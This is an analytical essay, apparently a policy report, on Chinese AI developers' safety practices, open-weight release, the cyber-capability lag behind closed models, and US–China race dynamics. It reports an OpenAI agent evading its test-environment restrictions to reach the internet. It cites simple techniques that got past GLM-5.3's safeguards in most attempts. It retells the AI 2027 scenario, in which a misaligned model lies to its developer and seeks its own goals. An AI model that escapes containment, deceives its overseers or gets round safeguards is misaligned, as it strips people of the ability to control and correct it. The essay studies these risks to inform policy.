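*Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Chinese developers compete hard on price even as their models grow. Moonshot charges a third less per token for K3.1 Pro than for K3, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi charge even less. Low prices leave less money for things customers do not pay for, such as safety work.

Competition also weakens the case for one developer filtering alone. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash was already better at writing exploits than the released K3.1 Pro. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can use DeepSeek's model, so filtering protects the public much better if several developers do it.

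Outsiders also have little time to test Moonshot's models before the irreversible release of their weights. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after launch and K3.1 Pro's after 12 days, so it gave outsiders only one more day despite its greater concern about hacking. UK AISI published its network results 34 days after the weights were released.

Scarce compute is a more plausible obstacle to some precautions than to others. UK AISI spent about $42 on each successful attack by K3.1 Pro, so even a small company can afford many such tests. Training a second version of a model with nearly three trillion parameters, to compare versions with and without certain data, costs far more, though Moonshot did it anyway. But several people who spoke to Asia Society argued that US limits on compute can undermine safety, and those limits have since grown stricter.

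The shortage also uses up staff time, because engineers have to adapt models to Chinese chips. This matters most at startups such as Moonshot, which have far fewer people than Alibaba or ByteDance. Building realistic attack tests requires specialists, and a small team may have to pull them from work on the next model. Outside testers could do some of this work if developers gave them early access.

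Open release may be the hardest practice to change because companies and the state both benefit from it. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents K3's release as a challenge to Western companies that keep their best technology private. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the preceding year. A company that kept its best weights private would give up some of this reach and official praise. Beijing's July talks with developers and Alibaba's move toward closed models suggest that open release could become less common, though perhaps for commercial or security reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

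The record before the autumn does not suggest that safety practice improves by itself as models get better. Between the winter of 2025 and July 2026, Z.ai's overall grade fell from D to D− and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's stayed at D−, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Changes in the reviewers or indicators may explain part of the decline. Practice may also have improved since July, because several developers have taken new precautions.

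### When US developers adopted their frameworks

The three leading US developers wrote their frameworks well before their models had the abilities the frameworks were meant to guard against. The dates are clearest for biological misuse, because all three later added protections when they could no longer rule out that a model had reached, or was close to, a dangerous level.

| Developer | Framework published | First model with added protections against biological misuse | Time between |
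|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 20 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 19 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 15 months |

OpenAI had even longer for hacking. It first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable in this area in February 2026, more than two years after publishing its framework.

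Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft in February 2025, the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. This outside deadline may have prompted companies to act that had not done so earlier. It did not prompt Z.ai to act, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese signatory had kept the Seoul commitments.

Publishing a framework early does not guarantee working protections. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists published frameworks for all five US companies it covers, but it was unclear how far two of them had implemented theirs. US developers have also weakened some of their promises, but publishing early gave them time to build tests and safeguards before they needed them.

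Chinese developers have adopted safety measures after their models gained the relevant capabilities. DeepSeek published its safety policy around the beginning of December 2026, after V4.1-Flash had solved 85.7% of Moonshot's exploit tasks. Moonshot filtered its training data after K3 had completed a simulated network attack. The delay is also long when measured from GPT-4-level capability. Anthropic published its safety framework six months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI after nine months and Google DeepMind after 14. DeepSeek published its policy about 31 months after a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

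Chinese developers started on safety later, but they may progress faster than US companies did because they can copy tests and procedures that those companies had to invent. However, they will have to implement them while releasing models that already need them.

### What developers promise and what to watch for

Chinese developers have begun to make more specific promises. Moonshot says it wants dangerous capabilities to spread gradually, and argues that open models help defenders check old software that nobody else examines. DeepSeek has promised stricter release requirements, a notable change for a company that did not join the second round of Chinese industry commitments, according to AI Frontiers.

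The next flagship releases will show whether developers keep these promises, and several could appear before March 2027, when forecasters think a Chinese model is likely to equal Claude Fable 5. The strongest sign of improvement would be a developer delaying or restricting a major release because of a test result and publishing that result. MiniMax has come close by reserving some of M4's abilities for approved research institutions. DeepSeek could provide another sign by releasing its next model and the assessments its policy calls for on the same day.

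Moonshot's most informative result would come from training a filtered model to hack again and reporting how much of the ability returns. A longer gap between launch and open release would also help if outsiders such as UK AISI could finish their tests in that time. Their tests of the hosted version would show whether it had begun to refuse to carry out attacks. The regulatory change to look for is a binding duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release, because export rules alone could leave testing unchanged.

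Most of these signs could appear while Chinese models are still months behind. Moonshot's three-month margin will not be properly tested until one of its models equals the best US models in hacking. If Moonshot published that model's weights at once, it would mean that the company had kept the margin only while doing so required little sacrifice.

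## GLM-5.3 and the effect of open weights close to the frontier

An open-weight model can make attacks much easier while it is still months behind the best closed models. The clearest example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on August 14, 2026, publishing the weights about two weeks later. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model could build working attacks on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, for roughly $1,000 each.

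### The Firefox experiment

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so the repair for a security flaw appears in the source code before the update reaches users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. To avoid drawing attention to these repairs, Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements and, as its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains, usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after the update. But anyone who recognises a change as a security repair can work back to the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

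In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap with the resources of an unsophisticated hacker. The model had a few simple tools, the current version of Firefox and whatever information was public on the day that version came out. According to the German AI news site KIberblick (*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026), it received one instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then worked without help. Its goal was to create a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

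GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The $1,000 covers only the computing for one attack. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so an attacker starting from scratch would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success.

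The result also depended partly on luck. Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, and future attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues are not very reassured by Chrome's resistance, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

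The experiment matters because finding flaws and combining them into a working attack used to take rare expertise, which larger attacks also require, even though stealing files from browsers is far from a global catastrophe. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model already had this skill. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, published in June, it built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches. An open model was doing similar work about four months later, although the two experiments had different goals, so their success rates are not comparable.

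No safeguard interfered with Epoch AI's experiment at any of the companies that ran GLM-5.3, including Z.ai. Epoch AI's researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience supports their finding about GLM-5.3.

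### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time between when a capability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. During that time, defenders with access to the closed model have a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model that nobody supervises.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures the gap in hacking ability. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 are suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. UK AISI also had models attack simulated company networks from start to finish.

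| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

UK AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range describes GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, since V4 Pro did worse on the network. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it used only a few networks. A model can also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next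 step.

These lags are close to the four to eight months that other testers had found for general capability that spring. But UK AISI was comparing open models with closed ones released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It warned that open models might not match those jumps after the same lag.

Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 to have strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview, and Z.ai published the model less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated a somewhat longer lag in mid-October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By December, UK AISI thought the gap had stayed broadly the same. Open-weight models have therefore remained roughly half a year behind the frontier, while the abilities that become public have grown much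 more dangerous.

The next jump in capability would be hard to predict from the size of a company's training runs. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, yet it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of writing attacks. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, Z.ai calls this hacking ability emergent and says it "developed faster than we expected." Axios reports, however, that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding flaws. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, so by that measure the lag in this one dangerous skill had already disappeared.

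#### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic used the window to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla's Bobby Holley as arguing that this kind of work favours defenders in the long run. An attacker could once spend months finding a single flaw that the software's makers had missed. If a model makes every flaw easy to find, the makers can find them too, leaving none for attackers to exploit.

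GLM-5.3 still found a way into Firefox after all those repairs. Until users install a repair, attackers can also use it as a clue to the flaw, so a burst of discoveries can increase the danger for a while. Besides finding flaws, defenders have to write the repairs, deliver them and get people to install them within the window.

Suppose a hospital network needs six months for all of this. With a lag of eight months, the middle of UK AISI's range for 2025, the network finishes two months before attackers have an open model. With a lag of five and a half months, the middle of the later range, it is exposed for two weeks, and with no lag it is exposed for all six months. Most organisations also start later than Glasswing's members did. The public version of Mythos, Fable 5, came out less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights.

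### An open model at the frontier

If the lag falls to zero and the leading developer publishes its model immediately, attackers and defenders get the new capability on the same day. Defenders could still catch up eventually, as Holley expects, but they would be under attack in the meantime. They might also have to start again with each new model that finds flaws the previous one missed.

An open-weight developer at the frontier could still give defenders time to prepare by letting them use a model before publishing it, as Z.ai did when it gave vetted partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for the models most capable of writing attacks. Because Z.ai was behind the frontier, defenders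 had already been using Mythos Preview for months before the two weeks began, but they would have only the two weeks if Z.ai were in the lead.

A developer can also monitor how people use a closed model, ban accounts and recall the model, but it can't do this with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. These systems work on Z.ai's own service, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out.

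Keeping a model closed does not prevent all misuse. The New York Times found that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed models to plan attacks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). But the companies that run those models can look for such users and cut them off. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals gain more from a weaker model they can run privately than from a stronger one that a provider monitors. A private model can help with every stage of a crime, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, and no provider sees the requests.

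A head start also helps most against hacking, because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Vaccines and protective equipment against a new pathogen take much longer, so a five-month head start would give less protection if an open model could help someone make a biological weapon. UK AISI tested only hacking and cautions against applying the lag it found to other abilities.

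### How much harm and how much help

GLM-5.3 has not yet caused a visible disaster. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) defends an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had become open in April. More than a month after Z.ai published a model with similar abilities, Lambert had found little public evidence that much had changed. A criminal with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious web page and then make use of what the attack steals.

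Lambert was less confident by the end of October, after a series of critical flaws were discovered in widely used software, but still expected companies to cope, at considerable cost. A month or two is also too short to draw a firm conclusion, since victims often discover intrusions late and criminals need time to adopt new tools. But the absence of a disaster is evidence against the strongest predictions from April, and it suggests that a model's success in tests is a poor measure of the damage it will do.

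Open weights also help defenders. A security team can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential code to another company, adapt the model to the team's software, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Open models are often cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. Z.ai argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools, and that a few closed developers should not decide who gets them. Project Glasswing gives some support to that argument, because it reached only selected defenders.

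Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion in July, goes further and expects a defence that stops one attack to stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who considers this overstated. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The disagreement is largely about speed. Delangue's view fits large technology companies better, because they can probably use an open model to defend themselves about as quickly as criminals can use it to attack. Papadatos's view fits the many organisations that install updates late.

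Open weights also benefit research that is largely unrelated to hacking. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights. Some of UK AISI's safety research also depends on such access. But most of this work does not need the most capable model available. A developer that waited six months before publishing the weights would preserve much of the benefit to research and most of the preparation window.

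### Whether a Chinese leader would keep publishing

Chinese developers have had good commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese customers are also reluctant to pay for software, so keeping a model closed earns a developer less in China than it would in the United States.

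These reasons are strongest for a developer that is behind. Suppose a company that publishes its model's weights keeps only 20% of the business, because other companies can host the model too. It earns more than it would from a closed model only if publishing increases total use more than fivefold. That is plausible for a little-known model that customers would otherwise ignore. The best model would attract customers anyway, so publishing would increase its use much less and cost the developer more revenue. Publishing would also give competitors a product to sell and reveal the design choices that US developers protect as trade secrets.

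Alibaba's behaviour fits this reasoning. In mid-November 2026, it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and kept the weights private (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). Alibaba had gained more than almost anyone from open release, but it can also sell access to a closed model through its large cloud business. The decision had a precedent in 2025, when the company kept Qwen3-Max closed while publishing its smaller models.

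Moonshot and Z.ai are short of chips, so they still have a reason to let other companies run their models. Open weights also reassure foreign customers who do not want to send data to a Chinese company, and that advantage would remain if the two developers reached the frontier. The Chinese government promotes open models but has also considered restricting foreign access to the best ones.

If a Chinese company with a large cloud business took the lead, it would therefore probably keep its best model closed for at least some months. A startup in the lead might still publish its model's weights, especially if it expected a rival to publish an equally good model soon. This is a serious possibility because China has many competing developers, and one company's restraint would not stop another from publishing.

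### Being open and being Chinese

If the leading model were open, the loss of monitoring and recall would be the same whether its developer was in Hangzhou or California:

| Leading model | Developer can monitor and withdraw it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, US | Yes | Until someone publishes an equal model |
| Closed, Chinese | Yes | The same, for defenders whom the developer admits |
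| Open, US or Chinese | No | Only the time the developer allows before publishing |

The two effects are easy to confuse because the best open models are Chinese. On December 3, 2026, by Raschka's measure of general capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and Ergo became the best open model, the window would be nearly three months longer, even if their models kept improving at the same rate. If Amazon then published a model equal to the best closed ones, the window would disappear without any Chinese involvement.

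A developer's nationality does affect who gets the head start. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and a leading Chinese developer would choose its own partners. If a closed Chinese model took the lead and its developer gave early access only to Chinese partners, as MiniMax plans to do with M4's hacking abilities, Western software companies could lack access to the best tool for finding flaws in their own software. US and British government testers might also have to wait for the public release.

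A developer's nationality also determines which government can impose rules before release. The US government can require an American developer to test its model first, but it has little power over a Chinese developer until the model is public, and open weights can't be recalled after that. It has not yet fully used the power it has. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models covers certain closed models and apparently leaves out open ones.

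## AI 2027 and the use of a lead to slow down

A lead gives defenders time to repair software, and it can also give the leading developer time to make a model safe before building a stronger one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent and has to decide whether to stop using a model that may be working against the company.

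AI 2027 is useful because it explains how a close Chinese rival could contribute to a catastrophe without ever taking the lead, though a scenario cannot show what would really happen.

### How DeepCent stays close

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. The lag was a good forecast, since most real estimates for 2026 are within a few months of it. In the scenario, the Chinese government then starts merging the country's AI developers around DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. In reality, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek still compete with one another, and distillation gives them some of a US model's skills but not its weights.

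In AI 2027, DeepCent gets close to OpenBrain by using Agent-2, a model stolen from OpenBrain. Even so, it advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much compute. By August 2027 it is two months behind, and new export controls make the gap more likely to grow than shrink.

By then, a two-month lead is large, because OpenBrain's models speed up its research on methods tenfold in June and 25-fold in August. At the midpoint of 17.5, OpenBrain does 35 months of ordinary research in two months. DeepCent's models give it a tenfold speed-up, so it would need about three and a half months to catch up if OpenBrain stopped, or less if DeepCent's models improved in the meantime. How long a leader can stop without losing its lead depends on this forward-looking lag.

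### The two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Agent-4 now does most of the company's research. The team wants to stop using it, but a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to pause.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development, and Agent-4 helps build successors that serve its own goals. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a false peace between their countries. In 2030, the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

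In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December, DeepCent has caught up, so OpenBrain's two-month lead has given it roughly two months for safety work.

OpenBrain regains the lead only because the US government makes other American companies sell it most of their chips, which gives it five times DeepCent's compute. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it keeps going because slowing down would put it further behind. It ends up with a misaligned superintelligence that secretly offers to betray China. Even in the better ending, a Chinese developer that never leads is dangerous, because it has no lead that would let it slow down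 for safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither path.

### How much time a lead buys

The argument behind the two endings does not depend on the plot:

1. A developer that is m months ahead can do at most about m months of extra safety work before its rival catches up.
2. At parity, it has no time to spare.
3. A close Chinese rival therefore makes US models more dangerous, even if it never takes the lead.

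A little algebra shows when the m-month limit holds. Suppose the leader is ahead by g months of its normal progress. The rival moves at v times the leader's normal pace, and the leader slows to s times that pace. The rival catches up after

t = g / (v − s)

months. If the rival is as fast as the leader normally is, v equals 1. A leader three months ahead can then stop for three months or work at half speed for six. Either way, it frees three months' worth of effort for safety, exactly as the argument assumes.

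The leader has more room to slow down if its rival is slower. If v is 0.8, the leader can stop for almost four months. It can also slow to 0.8 permanently, keep its lead and put a fifth of its effort into safety. Some precautions require about that much. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

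The rival may also slow down when the leader stops releasing models, because it would no longer have the leader's new models to distill. DeepSeek's researchers thought that Chinese developers would fall three to six months further behind without distillation. A Chinese company could still distill other US developers' models unless they stopped releasing them too. Uncertainty about the size of the lead would shorten the slowdown, because estimates of the Chinese lag have differed by months for the same model and a leader determined to stay ahead would have to plan for the shortest.

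The claim that parity leaves no time to spare is weaker. It applies only to a developer that refuses to fall behind even briefly. At parity, a company that can tolerate two months in second place can spend those two months on safety. In an ordinary market it would lose sales, but in *AI 2027* it could lose its chance to control the future, because the rival's AI would be improving itself in the meantime. Someone who expects gradual progress should therefore worry less about parity than someone who expects AI research to be fully automated soon.

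### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 and held back a finished model, even as it faced close American rivals. The decisions followed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. It used the pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

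On September 20, an agent got around the restrictions on its test environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its latest models and abandoned the run involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the pause ended on October 1 and that frontier training now has no live internet access. The August work had evidently made monitoring good enough to catch the escape quickly, but two weeks had not been enough to fix every weakness that would let an agent escape.

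During this second pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

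The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model in December, so even if every US company had halted completely for that long, the US would have lost little more than a quarter of its lead over China.

#### How far rivals figured

OpenAI mentioned neither China nor any competitor in its August statement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had said it did not need one, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The pause suggests that a company with close rivals can slow down at least somewhat.

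The pause is not a clean test, however, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra and may have believed it was ahead. It had other reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if it had not paused. By September the company was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which may have made it easier to give up some training.

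The companies gave more weight to rivals when they discussed longer slowdowns. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder reports that they argued every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

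Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one developer would achieve much less than a joint pause. It wanted leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai infer that both the United States and China would have to take part.

The US government cited China most directly as a reason not to pause. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI paused again less than two weeks later, so China's progress did not prevent pauses of a week or two, but it was already an argument against longer ones.

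### The nearest rival is usually American

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, blamed a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, not one with China. In late October, models from the three leading US developers were tied on Artificial Analysis's index, so each company had two close American rivals.

*AI 2027* plays this down, because by the summer of 2027 OpenBrain's US competitors are about six months behind and DeepCent is the only close rival. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, explores the alternative, with two American companies only one month behind OpenBrain.

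Suppose the leader's closest American rival is one month behind. Chinese progress then matters mainly if American companies slow down together. The table shows how long US developers can pause before someone overtakes the leader, assuming every rival that continues moves at the leader's normal pace.

| Chinese lag | Leader stops alone | All US developers stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 6 months |
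| 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| None | No time | No time |

If the Chinese lag shrinks from six months to one month, US developers acting together have five fewer months in which to slow down. A leader acting alone loses no time, because its US rivals would catch up before the Chinese developer did. The claim that a close Chinese rival raises the risk is therefore strongest where a law or an agreement could hold back all the American companies at once.

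### Whether a longer lead would go to safety

A developer can also use its lead to go faster. In mid-2026 of the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is six months behind, and OpenBrain is using its models mainly to speed up its own research. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains the lead in early 2028, and the US president responds by choosing to race for military and economic dominance. Some safety researchers ask for more time that April, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

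Real companies face the same temptation. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" on the same day that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no developer could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Such a system could speed up safety research, but it could just as easily speed up the development of more capable AI, which makes that research urgent.

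How much safety work is lost when a leader loses its lead depends on how much of the lead it would have used for safety. If a US developer with a six-month lead would have used a tenth of it this way, parity means about 18 fewer days of safety work, compared with six months if it would have used the whole lead. OpenAI's pauses show that the share isn't zero, but they are too short and too recent to show what a company would do with a long, secure lead.

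Regulation could raise the share. In July 2026, the same nonprofit published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which US presidential candidates offer competing plans for AI. According to the consultancy blog SmarterX, Plan C would "burn the lead" through strong safety rules, while Plan D would race ahead with light ones. The nonprofit prefers Plan A, a slowdown agreed with China.

### When a lead would matter most

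How much a lead is worth depends on when AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published the scenario, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They have revised the dates several times since:

| Revision | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Median for a superhuman coder moved back by a year and a half |
| December 2025 | New model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one |
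| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | "Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" |

The December figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the April figure from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last row quotes the title of the group's November update.

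If the latest date is right, the relevant lag is close to the present three to nine months, and neither Huawei's later chips nor new Chinese chip factories will arrive in time to change it much. If the date is around 2030, China's success in making chips would matter far more. The date moved about as far in one direction as in the other within 20 months, so neither date is a safe basis for policy.

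### Whether parity makes an agreement easier

A country that expects to win a race has little reason to call it off. Parity could reduce the risk, because if neither side expects to win, both might prefer to slow down together.

The scenario gives this idea only limited support. In August 2027, China is behind and wants an arms control treaty, but American officials would rather extend their lead. In the slowdown ending, the two countries have equally capable models by December but still fail to agree. The United States has five times the compute and can expect to pull ahead again, and neither government trusts the other to keep its word. Equally capable models may not be enough for an agreement if one country has far more chips.

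Parity also makes small violations more tempting. Suppose both countries switched off their AI chips, but one secretly kept 5% running. If research speed is proportional to compute, that country would gain about 18 days of normal progress in a year. That gain would hardly matter to a leader six months ahead, but it could put one of two equal rivals in front. An agreement near parity would therefore need stricter checks.

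*Plan A* relies on such checks. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly and openly. Kokotajlo would have them disclose everything except their models' weights. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, but its creators admitted that the governments it was addressed to would probably not listen.

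#### How Chinese readers received the scenario

An agreement would also require Chinese officials to see the danger in similar terms. The Chinese reaction to *AI 2027* in April 2025 is slight evidence of whether they do. Within a day or so of its release, the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper carried an article about it with a timeline that left out everything about China. Its readers could learn that AI might escape control, but not that a race between the United States and China might be the cause.

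A thread about AI 2027 on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views in a few days. Many contributors objected to China's role as the antagonist, and some dismissed the forecast as half science fiction or an attempt to influence US policy. One blogger retold the whole story, including the theft and the threat to Taiwan, and labeled it science fiction. The scenario's website remained accessible in China.

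The cuts could have come from cautious writers, editors or officials, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing thinks. The complaints are more informative, because Chinese readers who see the argument about leads as a case for keeping China behind are unlikely to accept it as a reason for restraint.

#### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments began talking in the autumn of 2026, while Chinese models were still months behind. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

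Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that commitment.

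These contacts show that the two countries can start talking without parity, but not that either would make concessions, because nothing announced so far limits the training of AI models or lets one country check what the other is building. The incident channel could still be useful even without such measures. If a model escaped from a Chinese developer, for example, as one did from OpenAI in September, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington, and each side would learn something about how the other handles an escaped model.

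## Race models and how much weaker safety practice would add to global risk

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a close rival pushes a developer to skip precautions. Mathematical models of this idea make it easier to see what the conclusion depends on. In two of them, written 13 years apart, an extra competitor usually makes a race more dangerous. Neither model includes a competitor that is simply less careful than the rest, so estimating the added risk from weaker Chinese safety practice requires a further calculation.

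### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

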